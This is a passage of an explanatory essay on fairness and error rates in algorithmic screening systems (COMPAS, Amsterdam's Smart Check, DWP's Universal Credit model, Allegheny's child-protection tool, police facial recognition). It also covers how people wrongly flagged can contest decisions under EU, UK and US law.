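This explains a dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool used to score defendants in Florida. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both races. Chouldechova checked 6,150 of the same records, in which 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, and found that both claims were correct. Her regression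 figures imply false positive rates of about 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, charge and previous offences narrowed the gap but did not close it.

An operator that wants equal false positive rates has to let either sensitivity or precision differ between the groups. In the example, it could keep precision at 50% and reduce group B's false positive rate to 6.7% only by cutting sensitivity there to about 27%, missing 1,467 of the 2,000 rule-breakers. Chouldechova calculated that the same approach with COMPAS would miss about 70% of the black defendants who went on to reoffend. She thought it might often be better to let precision differ. If both groups in the example had a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 6.7%, the flags would be correct 50% of the time in group A and 69% of the time in group B.

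The proof rules out exact equality on all three measures, but an operator may still be able to narrow all three gaps at once. Suppose the operator had set the threshold for group B too low, so that the system caught 80% of rule-breakers there and wrongly flagged 30% of innocent people, with a precision of 40%. Raising the threshold until group B reached the figures in the table would bring it closer to group A on every measure.

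### Punishment and help

Which measure matters most depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag brings a penalty, the false positive rate determines how much of it falls on innocent people. Chouldechova showed that, among innocent people, the difference between two groups' average penalties equals the extra penalty for a flag multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If a flag added six months in custody, innocent people in group B would serve about two weeks more on average than those in group A.

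When a flag brings an offer of help, the people harmed are those who needed help but were missed, so equal sensitivity across groups matters more than equal rates of wrongful flags. American probation officers use one risk score to decide who should get support to stay out of trouble. People offered support they don't need can usually decline it, but people who are overlooked may never know it was available. Many flags can both help and harm. A child protection visit may rescue a child from neglect, but it is frightening for parents who have done nothing wrong.

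Precision matters most to someone who has to act on a single flag, such as a judge or a benefits officer. Using the same probability threshold for everyone tends to produce roughly similar precision across groups. In the example, though, flags have a likelihood ratio of 9 in group A and only 4 in group B. Group B's higher base rate makes up the difference, so a person in group B can be flagged on weaker evidence about their own conduct.

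### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Unequal base rates are only one cause of unequal errors, and the base rates in an operator's records may be wrong. A machine-learning system learns from past cases that officials have labelled, and the labels depend on where they looked. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups break a rule, but inspectors catch 30% of the rule-breakers in one group and 60% in the other. The records will show base rates of 3% and 6%, and a system trained on them will rate the second group as twice as risky. An audit against the same records won't reveal the mistake, because it counts everyone the inspectors missed as innocent.

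The COMPAS data have the same weakness, because they record arrests rather than offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people counted as false positives probably did reoffend.

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare screening system that avoided these problems. Smart Check, a machine-learning model, scored applications for social assistance and flagged some for a closer look. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the model used 15 pieces of data on matters such as housing, income, assets and previous benefits. It did not use ethnic background or gender. Staff checked every flag, and a different employee made the final decision on the application.

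*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation by the journalism group Lighthouse Reports, describes how the city trained its Smart Check model on past investigations. The city admitted that its staff had labelled cases partly by subjective judgement. It tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators then re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained the following figures for the original model.

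| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Flags on non-Dutch applicants were correct more often, but non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants with nothing wrong. The figures imply that, by the investigators' labels, about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. Because these rates differed, the model could not have performed equally for both groups on every measure.

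Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged. The gap on that measure was about 30%, compared with 70% for false positive rates. A group with few innocent members scores low on this measure even if the system wrongly flags most of them. The gap by nationality was far wider, with non-Western applicants almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged.

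The city corrected the model by giving some past cases more weight in training. Cases that deserved investigation counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality and for less if not, and cases that did not deserve it were weighted the opposite way. In tests, this nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But it widened the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than others.

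In 2023, Amsterdam used the corrected model on all incoming applications for about three months, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, but they did not find problems at a noticeably higher rate than staff had before. The city shelved the model that November.

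Lighthouse Reports could not establish why the bias reversed. A correction fitted to old cases can overshoot when new applicants differ, and three months of applications from one city may be too few to rule out chance in some subgroups. The excess investigations probably occurred because the threshold was too low for real applicants. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of people.

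Amsterdam's tests found bias in its staff's decisions as well as in Smart Check. Staff had been more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, though in their case Dutch applicants fared worse than non-Dutch ones. Most operators never run such tests. Rotterdam, for example, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

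### Universal Credit advances and unusual records

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays advances to people who have claimed Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and need money before their first payment. Since 2021, a machine-learning model has scored requests for these advances for fraud. DWP staff review the requests the model refers and approve or refuse each one. According to DWP's official record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model was trained to predict the outcomes of past advances, so it too learned from officials' earlier decisions.

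DWP's published audit, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It reports how often the model referred each group and how often staff then refused the advance, which DWP counts as a correct referral. Each figure is a ratio to a comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Referral rate | Share of referrals correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
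| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Reported an illness | Did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model was about as precise for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, and the small difference could be chance. But it referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so it must also have wrongly referred them more than twice as often. It referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and a larger share of the older group's referrals were wrong, so their rate of wrongful referral was more than 2.8 times as high.

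DWP accepts a higher referral rate when the share of correct referrals is also higher, in effect judging the model by its precision. It adds that fraudsters lie about themselves, so a fraudulent request may resemble honest ones from a particular group. This is a good reason not to treat the base rates as evidence that any group cheats more. It also means honest members of a group may face more checks because criminals have imitated people like them.

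The figure for people aged 66 and over shows how screening can misjudge people with unusual records. Universal Credit is for people of working age, so hardly anyone that old applies. Those who do have a younger partner or moved from tax credits, and they make up 0.1% of the audit's data. A model with so few examples can easily mistake an older couple's ordinary circumstances for fraud. DWP warns that the ratio of 49 is unreliable because the group is so small, but even a much smaller true ratio would be serious. Northern Irish families who flew home through Dublin had a similar problem with HMRC's check, which used a fixed rule and no AI. The check treated their ordinary journeys as suspicious because it was designed around how other people travel.

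Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier version of the audit hid the results for particular ages and nationalities. That version said DWP expected disparities linked to age and disability because older and disabled people already receive more Universal Credit. In the 2025 figures, the model referred people who reported an illness much less often than others. DWP still cannot test for disparities by race or sex because too few of the people the model referred answered its optional equality questions. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

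The model has directly saved little money. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports a letter to MPs in which the department's top official put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. DWP credits its other controls with preventing far more. It would not tell Trendall whether the model's savings exceeded its cost.

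The number of honest claimants the model referred is unpublished, but it can be roughly estimated. DWP says the model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as random checks would. If random checks found fraud in 5% of requests, about 14.5% of referrals would be correct, and the 7,000 refusals would mean about 41,000 wrongful referrals. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because DWP runs no regular random checks to measure the exact rate of fraud, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Most of these people probably lost little, since the median delay for a referred request that staff approved was one day. Anyone whom staff wrongly refused would have lost more, and the audit would count them as a correct referral.

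DWP promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities in age and nationality. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, closed its own inquiry in August 2026. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that classified information had satisfied it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. However, other data, such as a short history in the UK, can stand in for nationality. The audit found that non-UK nationals were referred 2.27 times as often, a disparity that exists even if the model never used nationality, though the audit did not separate EU citizens from the rest.

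DWP has since begun testing a larger use of AI, a model that picks existing Universal Credit claims for review while staff make every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), published on 19 November. A wrongful flag here could do more harm than a day's delay, because people under review have to prove again that they qualify. In October an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures.

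### Risk factors that come from being watched

American risk tools assign points for arrests, pending charges and missed court dates, so people whom the police watch closely score higher, even if they will never commit a violent offence. Pollanen calls the resulting limit on precision the Surveillance Ceiling. It is lower for the more heavily policed group, even if both groups offend at the same rate.

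The theorem concerns systems that flag anyone with enough risk markers. It assumes that both groups have the same base rate, that real cases have the same number of markers on average in each group, that innocent people have more markers in the more heavily policed group, and that the markers are independent of each other given a person's group and guilt. Under these assumptions, sensitivity is equal in both groups, but the false positive rate is higher in the more heavily policed one, which lowers the likelihood ratio and the precision there.

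The gap grows quickly because a flag requires several markers at once. Suppose each marker appears on 15% of innocent people's records in one group and 35% in the other. A single marker is 2.3 times as common in the second group, but three particular markers together are almost 13 times as common if they occur independently. Real markers tend to occur together, so Pollanen relaxed the assumption of independence in an example with ten markers.

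| | Less policed | More policed |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 3% | 3% |
| Innocent people with each marker | 15% | 35% |
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Precision | 64% | 11% |

The mechanism is sound, but a gap this large depends on the tool being implausibly good for the less policed group. With a likelihood ratio of 6, the top of Pollanen's range for real tools, precision for that group would be only about 16%, not far above 11%. The gap would also shrink if offenders in the more policed group had more markers too, because the system would catch more of them. Pollanen calculated that a moderate difference of this kind would cut the gap in precision from about sixfold to fivefold.

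The COMPAS records are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants on average, and the tool's false positive rate for violent reoffending was 2.9 times as high for them (14.2% versus 4.9%). Differences in actual offending could produce a similar pattern, and Pollanen presents the comparison only as an illustration.

Changing the threshold cannot restore information that heavy policing has removed from the records. An operator could still drop the markers that mostly reflect police activity, such as arrests that never led to a charge, and look for evidence less affected by policing. The ceiling applies to a particular set of markers, so better evidence can raise it.

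### Who gets screened in the first place

Only people who are screened can be wrongly flagged, so even if a system has the same error rates for every group, most of its wrongful flags can fall on one group. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, 13.5% of residents are Black, but about half of the reports of child maltreatment involve a Black child. Black residents therefore face roughly six times as many reports per resident as everyone else. If staff wrongly investigated the same share of reports in every group, Black families would still face about six times as many needless investigations per resident.

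Unequal reporting may reflect both prejudice and real differences in risk. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites older studies in which doctors were more likely to report suspected abuse if the child was Black and to overlook it if the child was white. It also cites newer research that attributes much of the gap to poverty, which raises the risk of maltreatment.

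Tax audits can fall unequally on racial groups even when race is not used to select taxpayers. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so the paper infers it statistically from names and places of residence. An important source of the gap was audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low incomes. Among these people, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others.

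The researchers then simulated other ways of choosing which of these claimants to audit. Choosing the returns with the most unpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black claimants. Maximising precision, so that as few audits as possible found nothing, tended to increase their audit rate, as did focusing on wrongly claimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. An operator can therefore shift the burden between groups by changing what it counts as a success. The study counted all audits, so it does not show how many of the extra ones fell on people who had filed correctly.

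In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's own early research supported the finding that it audited Black taxpayers disproportionately. That September he announced that the IRS would change how it selected audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit and some other credits, and would substantially cut the number done by post, which means fewer wrongful audits of low-paid workers whatever the error rate.

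### Counter-evidence from Allegheny County

Algorithms can also reduce racial disparities. Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County have used a predictive model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The model uses county records on the family to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years. It does not use race. Reports that score above 17 normally go to investigation unless a supervisor decides otherwise. Before 2016, staff could see the same records but had little guidance on how to use them.

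Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 reports from before and after the change. Before the change, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with similar scores and circumstances, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 3.3. The gap in removals within three months roughly halved, but this estimate is less certain because it was significant only at the 10% level. It came from comparing neglect reports with abuse reports, which staff must by law investigate regardless of the score.

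Most of the improvement came from the highest-scoring reports, where the default was to investigate. Screeners' decisions also became more alike, because the tool constrained those who had treated Black and white families most differently. The overall gap widened somewhat in later years, but the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted.

The researchers also estimated errors. They counted an investigation as unnecessary if it confirmed none of the allegations, and a report as missed if staff did not investigate it and a child was removed from home within six months. All of these figures are shares of each group's neglect reports.

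| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary investigations | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| Missed reports | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |

The tool narrowed the gap between Black and white families in who was investigated, but not in who was harmed by mistakes. Unnecessary investigations fell by 18% for both groups, so the ratio between them hardly changed. Missed reports fell by 22% for white children but only 11% for Black children. Black children had been twice as likely as white children to be missed before the tool, and were 2.3 times as likely afterwards.

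Two of the researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped design the tool, so an independent replication would be useful. The measures of error also depend on decisions by the same child protection system, though the investigators and caseworkers did not see the scores. The researchers cite one supporting study, by Grimon and Mills, who randomized whether staff elsewhere had access to a risk score. When staff had access, fewer children went to hospital with injuries, and racial disparities in contact with the system fell. But only 4% of the children in that study were Black, and research on algorithms in other settings has had mixed results.

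The Allegheny study is still the best evidence here on whether a tool would be worse than the people who would otherwise decide, which is the question an operator usually faces. Allegheny kept a model that reduced the disparities its staff had produced. Amsterdam shelved a model that had failed to improve on its staff.

### Eight false alerts out of ten

Bias can be hard to detect or rule out when there are few errors to examine. In the year to September 2025, eight of the ten people wrongly matched by the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition were black. The BBC reported that Big Brother Watch called this "disturbing", while the police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

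Eight of the ten false alerts from the police cameras in London were for black people. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 44% to 97%. Whether that indicates bias depends on how many of the people who walked past the cameras were black, a figure the police have not published. About 13.5% of Londoners were black at the 2021 census. If the same were true of the passers-by and everyone ran an equal risk of a false alert, the chance of eight or more in ten would be about one in 260,000. If half of the passers-by were black, the chance would be about 5%. The camera vans mostly go to crime hotspots, where the black share of passers-by may be well above the city average, but it would have to be at least 44% for the imbalance to be statistically insignificant by the usual test.

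The cause may be the watchlist rather than the software. If black people are overrepresented on the list, a black passer-by is compared with more faces that resemble their own and is more likely to be mistaken for someone on it. Better software or a different list would reduce that risk.

At ten false alerts a year, it would take a decade to collect 100 from street use. If 80 of those fell on black people, the confidence interval would narrow to between 71% and 87%. The low error rate limits the harm but also makes it hard to measure how that harm is distributed. Laboratory tests can supply the missing data, because researchers can run thousands of searches with people whose identity and ethnicity they know. Such tests found that the Police National Database software falsely matched black women far more often than white people.

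## What a person needs to contest a flag

Every screening system produces some wrongful flags, so a lot depends on whether the people it wrongly flags can get them reversed. Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn of a flag, challenge it and have it reversed. It has six requirements:

1. Notice: the operator tells the person about the flag, in words they can understand and in time to respond.
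2. Reasons and evidence: the person learns what the operator thinks they did and sees the facts behind it.
3. A fair burden of proof: the operator has to make its case, or at least asks only for proof that an innocent person is likely to have.
4. No penalty while the challenge runs: payments, accounts and liberty stay as they were until someone has decided.
5. An independent decider: someone who had no part in the flag looks at it afresh and has the power to reverse it.
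6. A remedy: the operator restores what the person lost and corrects its records so that the flag does not come back.

Michigan's MiDAS, which worked by fixed rules, sent the people it accused notices that Gilman describes as designed to make them admit to fraud inadvertently. The state demanded penalties of 400% on top of the alleged overpayments, and more than a thousand of the accused went bankrupt. HMRC's child benefit check, which also used no AI, penalized parents before they could respond by stopping their payments, then put the burden of proof on them by asking up to 73 questions.

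An operator can't always wait for a challenge to be decided before acting on a flag. Police who think they have found a violent suspect, for example, cannot let him leave while a panel meets. In such cases a quick check has to replace the delay, and the flagged person's protection depends on how soon someone reviews their evidence and how willing the reviewer is to believe it.

### Transparency, explanation and human review

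Operators often offer one of these three as if it were enough. Transparency means publishing information about a system in general. Since March 2026, many American health insurers have had to post the percentage of treatment requests they refuse and the percentage they approve after an appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research organisation, points out that each figure combines all medical services except prescription drugs. A patient whose insurer has refused a scan cannot learn from these figures how often the insurer refuses scans or why it refused this one.

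An explanation of why a person was flagged helps only if somebody will act on it. A borrower may learn which late payment lowered a credit score and still find that nobody at the bank can change the decision. But people can sometimes overturn a flag without any explanation of the software. Someone whom a camera has mistaken for a wanted man can prove his identity with a passport, without knowing how the program measures faces.

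Human review can happen without the flagged person's knowledge. Staff check every computer hit on European air passengers, but the passengers are not normally told and so cannot point out a mistake. This review may prevent many wrongful flags from causing harm, but it does not help the people whose wrongful flags it misses to contest them.

### Where appeals lose people

Suppose an operator issues 10,000 wrongful flags. Of the people flagged, 60% understand the notice, 30% of those appeal, and 80% of those who appeal win.

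| Stage | Share who get through | People left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful flags | | 10,000 | |
| Understand the notice | 60% | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Appeal | 30% | 1,800 | 4,200 |
| Win | 80% | 1,440 | 360 |

The operator can truthfully report that four in five appeals succeed, even though it has corrected only 1,440 of its 10,000 mistakes. If the appeal panel made no errors, it would correct 360 more. If everyone understood the notice and the other rates stayed the same, the total corrected would rise to 2,400. The largest gain would come if the operator rechecked every flag without waiting for appeals, which would correct 8,000 mistakes if it spotted 80% of them.

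The losses before an appeal are also unlikely to be equal across groups, because people who are ill, short of time or not fluent in the language of the letter drop out more easily. If one group were half as likely as another to understand the notice, and half as likely to appeal once they understood it, only 3.6% of its wrongful flags would be corrected, a quarter of the other group's rate. The relative difference in uncorrected errors would be much smaller, at 9,640 against 8,560 in every 10,000 wrongful flags, because appeals correct so few for either group.

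### What a high reversal rate means

A reversal rate is the share of appeals that succeed, and a high one can mean that many flags are wrong, that people with good cases are the ones who appeal, or both. Bayes' rule separates the two causes. If the appeal panel always decides correctly, then

odds that an appealed flag is wrong = odds that any flag is wrong × (appeal rate of the wrongly flagged ÷ appeal rate of the correctly flagged)

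An 80% reversal rate on appeal doesn't show how many of an operator's flags are wrong, because that also depends on who appeals. If innocent and guilty people are equally likely to appeal, 80% of all flags are wrong. If innocent people are six times as likely to appeal, 40% are wrong, and if they are 36 times as likely, only 10% are. These figures assume that panels always decide correctly, but real panels also reverse some correct flags, for instance because they are lenient.

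The best recent figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of the people in Medicare, America's public health insurance for older and disabled people. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before certain treatments. The insurer checks every request without prior suspicion, so a denial works much like a flag. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the published figures do not separate its decisions from those of staff. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the numbers below, except the last two counts, which are calculated from the others.

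| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Reversed in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% |

Insurers reversed about 9% of all their denials. If every reversal corrected a real error, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to about 98%, if every unappealed denial was wrong. If unappealed denials were wrong half as often as appealed ones, insurers corrected only about a fifth of their wrongful denials.

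Patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the appealed denials in every year. This suggests that many more denials would be reversed if challenged, because if people had been appealing only their strongest cases, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the reversal rate should have fallen noticeably. The evidence is not proof, because the mix of plans and patients also changed. Members of Kaiser Permanente, which runs its own hospitals, appealed only 1.6% of denials and won 51% of the time, both the lowest among the large insurers. If people were carefully selecting which denials to appeal, a low appeal rate would tend to come with a high success rate.

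A reversal does not always mean that the insurer misjudged the request. KFF notes that the doctor may have left out documents and supplied them on appeal. In either case, the patient was penalized by having to wait for treatment during the appeal.

The wait matters most for patients leaving hospital, because someone who needs a bed this week gains little from winning an appeal next month. RISE Health's *OIG puts new numbers on Medicare Advantage prior authorization* reports findings by the US health department's inspector general on admissions to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover under nursing care. Plans refused 12% of requests and reversed 95% of the refusals that patients appealed.

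For 2025, KFF puts the reversal rate in Medicare Advantage at 67%. This does not show that appeals became harder to win, because KFF calculated the rate differently, using the six largest insurers' own percentages for non-urgent requests only. Rates were lower in the two other kinds of American insurance covered by the same data: 47% in privately run plans under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. When a Medicare Advantage plan rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review may make the plans examine their denials more carefully. Other differences between the markets could also explain the gap, but the suggestion fits the case for an independent reviewer, who can influence decisions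 without seeing most of them.

### Disputes with online platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets users complain to a platform that restricts their post or account, and then go to an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. The user pays nothing or a small fee. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

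Those cases are a tiny and unusual sample of the platforms' decisions, since each user had to know that the bodies existed and care enough to file. The 52% is therefore weak evidence of how often platforms are wrong. Some reversals also do not rest on a judgement about the post. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies, finds for the user by default if the platform fails to hand over the disputed content. That is a sensible rule on the burden of proof, but it raises the reversal rate for a reason unrelated to whether the original decision was right.

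The bodies are independent of the platforms, but they also lack the power to make binding decisions, which contestability requires. A user can win a dispute and the platform can still keep the post down or the account closed.

### Rights in EU and UK law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, whether it uses fixed rules or AI, when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions, the person can generally contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union have strengthened the article.

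The SCHUFA case (2023) concerned a German credit agency that calculated scores by computer and sold them to lenders. The agency argued that only the lender made a decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise neither company would have been accountable for the result, since the lender did not know how the agency had calculated it.

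In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their personal data. Telling the person how different data would have changed the outcome may be enough, but handing over a formula isn't. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

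Article 22 applies only to decisions "based solely on" automated processing, so an operator can put an employee at the end of the process and argue that the article no longer applies. The human who intervenes may also be one of the operator's own staff, so the article does not guarantee an independent decision-maker.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk AI system, such as one that helps decide who receives public benefits, to make a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers cases where a human made the final decision, so it fills part of the gap in the GDPR's Article 22, but it doesn't include a right to have the decision reversed.

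Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027. The postponement also covers the rules that define a high-risk system, so people probably won't be able to use the right until then.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of Article 22. Its main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, and operators can now make fully automated decisions in many more situations, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Operators must still tell people about the decision, hear their side, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. A decision counts as fully automated if no human was meaningfully involved. HMRC's staff suspended each family's child benefit by hand, so under the new wording those families' rights would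 depend on whether that step counted as meaningful involvement.

### Due process in the United States

In the United States, protection comes mainly from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds governments but not private companies. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they cut off someone's welfare payments. It later declined to require a hearing before officials stop disability benefits, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. American law covers some requirements that European data protection law leaves out.

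| Requirement | Data protection law, EU and UK | US due process, welfare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons and evidence | Yes, if the decision was fully automated | Yes |
| Fair burden of proof | Not specified | Varies between programmes |
| No penalty during the challenge | No | Yes, until the hearing |
| Independent decider | Operator's own staff may do it | Yes |
| Remedy | Compensation through the courts | Back payments, but damages are hard to win |

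Gilman argues that hearings are not enough against automated systems. A hearing examines only one claimant's case, even when a faulty program has made the same mistake in thousands. Hearings are close to useless if neither the claimant nor the judge can find out how the program works. Courts also award remedies years after the damage, and companies that run these systems for the state may argue that due process doesn't apply to them.

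*K.W. v. Armstrong*, an Idaho case, partly shows what a person needs to contest a flag. The state used a statistical formula, not machine learning, to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many of their budgets fell. Although the formula allocated money rather than looking for rule-breakers, the people affected had the same difficulty, because they could not tell why their budgets had changed. Their lawyers obtained the formula, which the state had treated as a trade secret, and found serious faults in the data behind it. In 2016 a federal court ruled that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated due process, and that the state had to fix it and give participants better means to challenge their budgets.

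The K.W. plaintiffs succeeded because they sued as a group and had lawyers and experts who could find the flaws in the formula. They would probably have failed in individual hearings. The people flagged by MiDAS waited longer for a similar chance. In 2019, more than three years after Michigan had stopped issuing findings without human review, a federal appeals court let their due process claims against state officials go ahead in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*.

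### Shaun Thompson's stop

Shaun Thompson volunteers with Street Fathers, which supports young people in areas affected by youth violence. On 23 February 2024, police stopped him after the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras near London Bridge matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to Inforrm, a media law blog, the brother was on bail, suspected of causing grievous bodily harm to Thompson.

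Officers told Thompson that he was a wanted man. When he asked what for, he later told the BBC, they replied "that's what we're here to find out". The stop lasted 30 minutes and ended when Thompson found photographs of his passport on his phone (Ball, 2026, *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*). Officers threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that backed his case, says officers also checked him for scars and tattoos, and kept him there although he had shown several identity documents.

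Thompson had notice straight away, but the officers could not tell him why they had stopped him. He had to prove that he was not the man in the photograph and could not leave while he did so. The officers who had acted on the alert also judged his answer. The stop ended because of a document that did not depend on his appearance. Without one, he would have had difficulty contesting a match to his brother, since people confuse brothers too. The Met later paid him an undisclosed sum to settle his claim for damages.

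### The High Court's ruling

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, also challenged the Met's policy on the cameras and lost on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court's official summary of the judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), they argued that the policy left officers too much freedom over where to use the cameras and whom to look for, not that live facial recognition is unlawful in principle. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a rule that interferes with privacy, expression or assembly must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

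The judges found the policy clear enough. It allows the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and important sites, or where police have specific intelligence that a wanted person will be present. It also lists who may go on a watchlist and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment and assess whether it is proportionate. The claimants objected that police could pick hotspots partly by "operational experience". The judges took this to mean the force's collective knowledge, used alongside crime data, rather than individual officers' hunches.

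According to Inforrm, the Met identifies hotspots by dividing London into hexagons and scoring each on three years of crime data. Those in the top quarter for their local police area qualify. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in the *Bridges* case because its policy set no clear limits on who could be on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. The Met's policy sets clear limits on both, and judges held that it did not have the faults found in *Bridges*.

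The ruling settles less than the headlines implied. The Met adopted the policy in September 2024, seven months after it stopped Thompson, so the judges were not deciding whether his stop was lawful. The claimants did not argue that using the cameras was disproportionate, and they brought no claim under the public sector equality duty, which obliges public bodies to consider the effect of their policies on different groups. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *Just saying*, add that nobody challenged the laboratory tests the Met relies on to show that its software treats racial groups equally. The judges accepted that police might have reused a watchlist in two places, but drew no conclusion, because the case was about the policy's wording, not how officers follow it.

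The judges also refused to admit expert reports on the cameras' reach and effectiveness, because these did not bear on whether the policy was lawful. This kind of lawsuit is therefore poorly suited to showing that a system works badly. Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer quoted by Ball, thinks the judges' approach is defensible but asks where people should take such concerns if not to court. The case did not concern any of the six requirements. Even if the policy were clear about where the cameras go, it could still leave a wrongly matched person to argue with the officers who stopped him.

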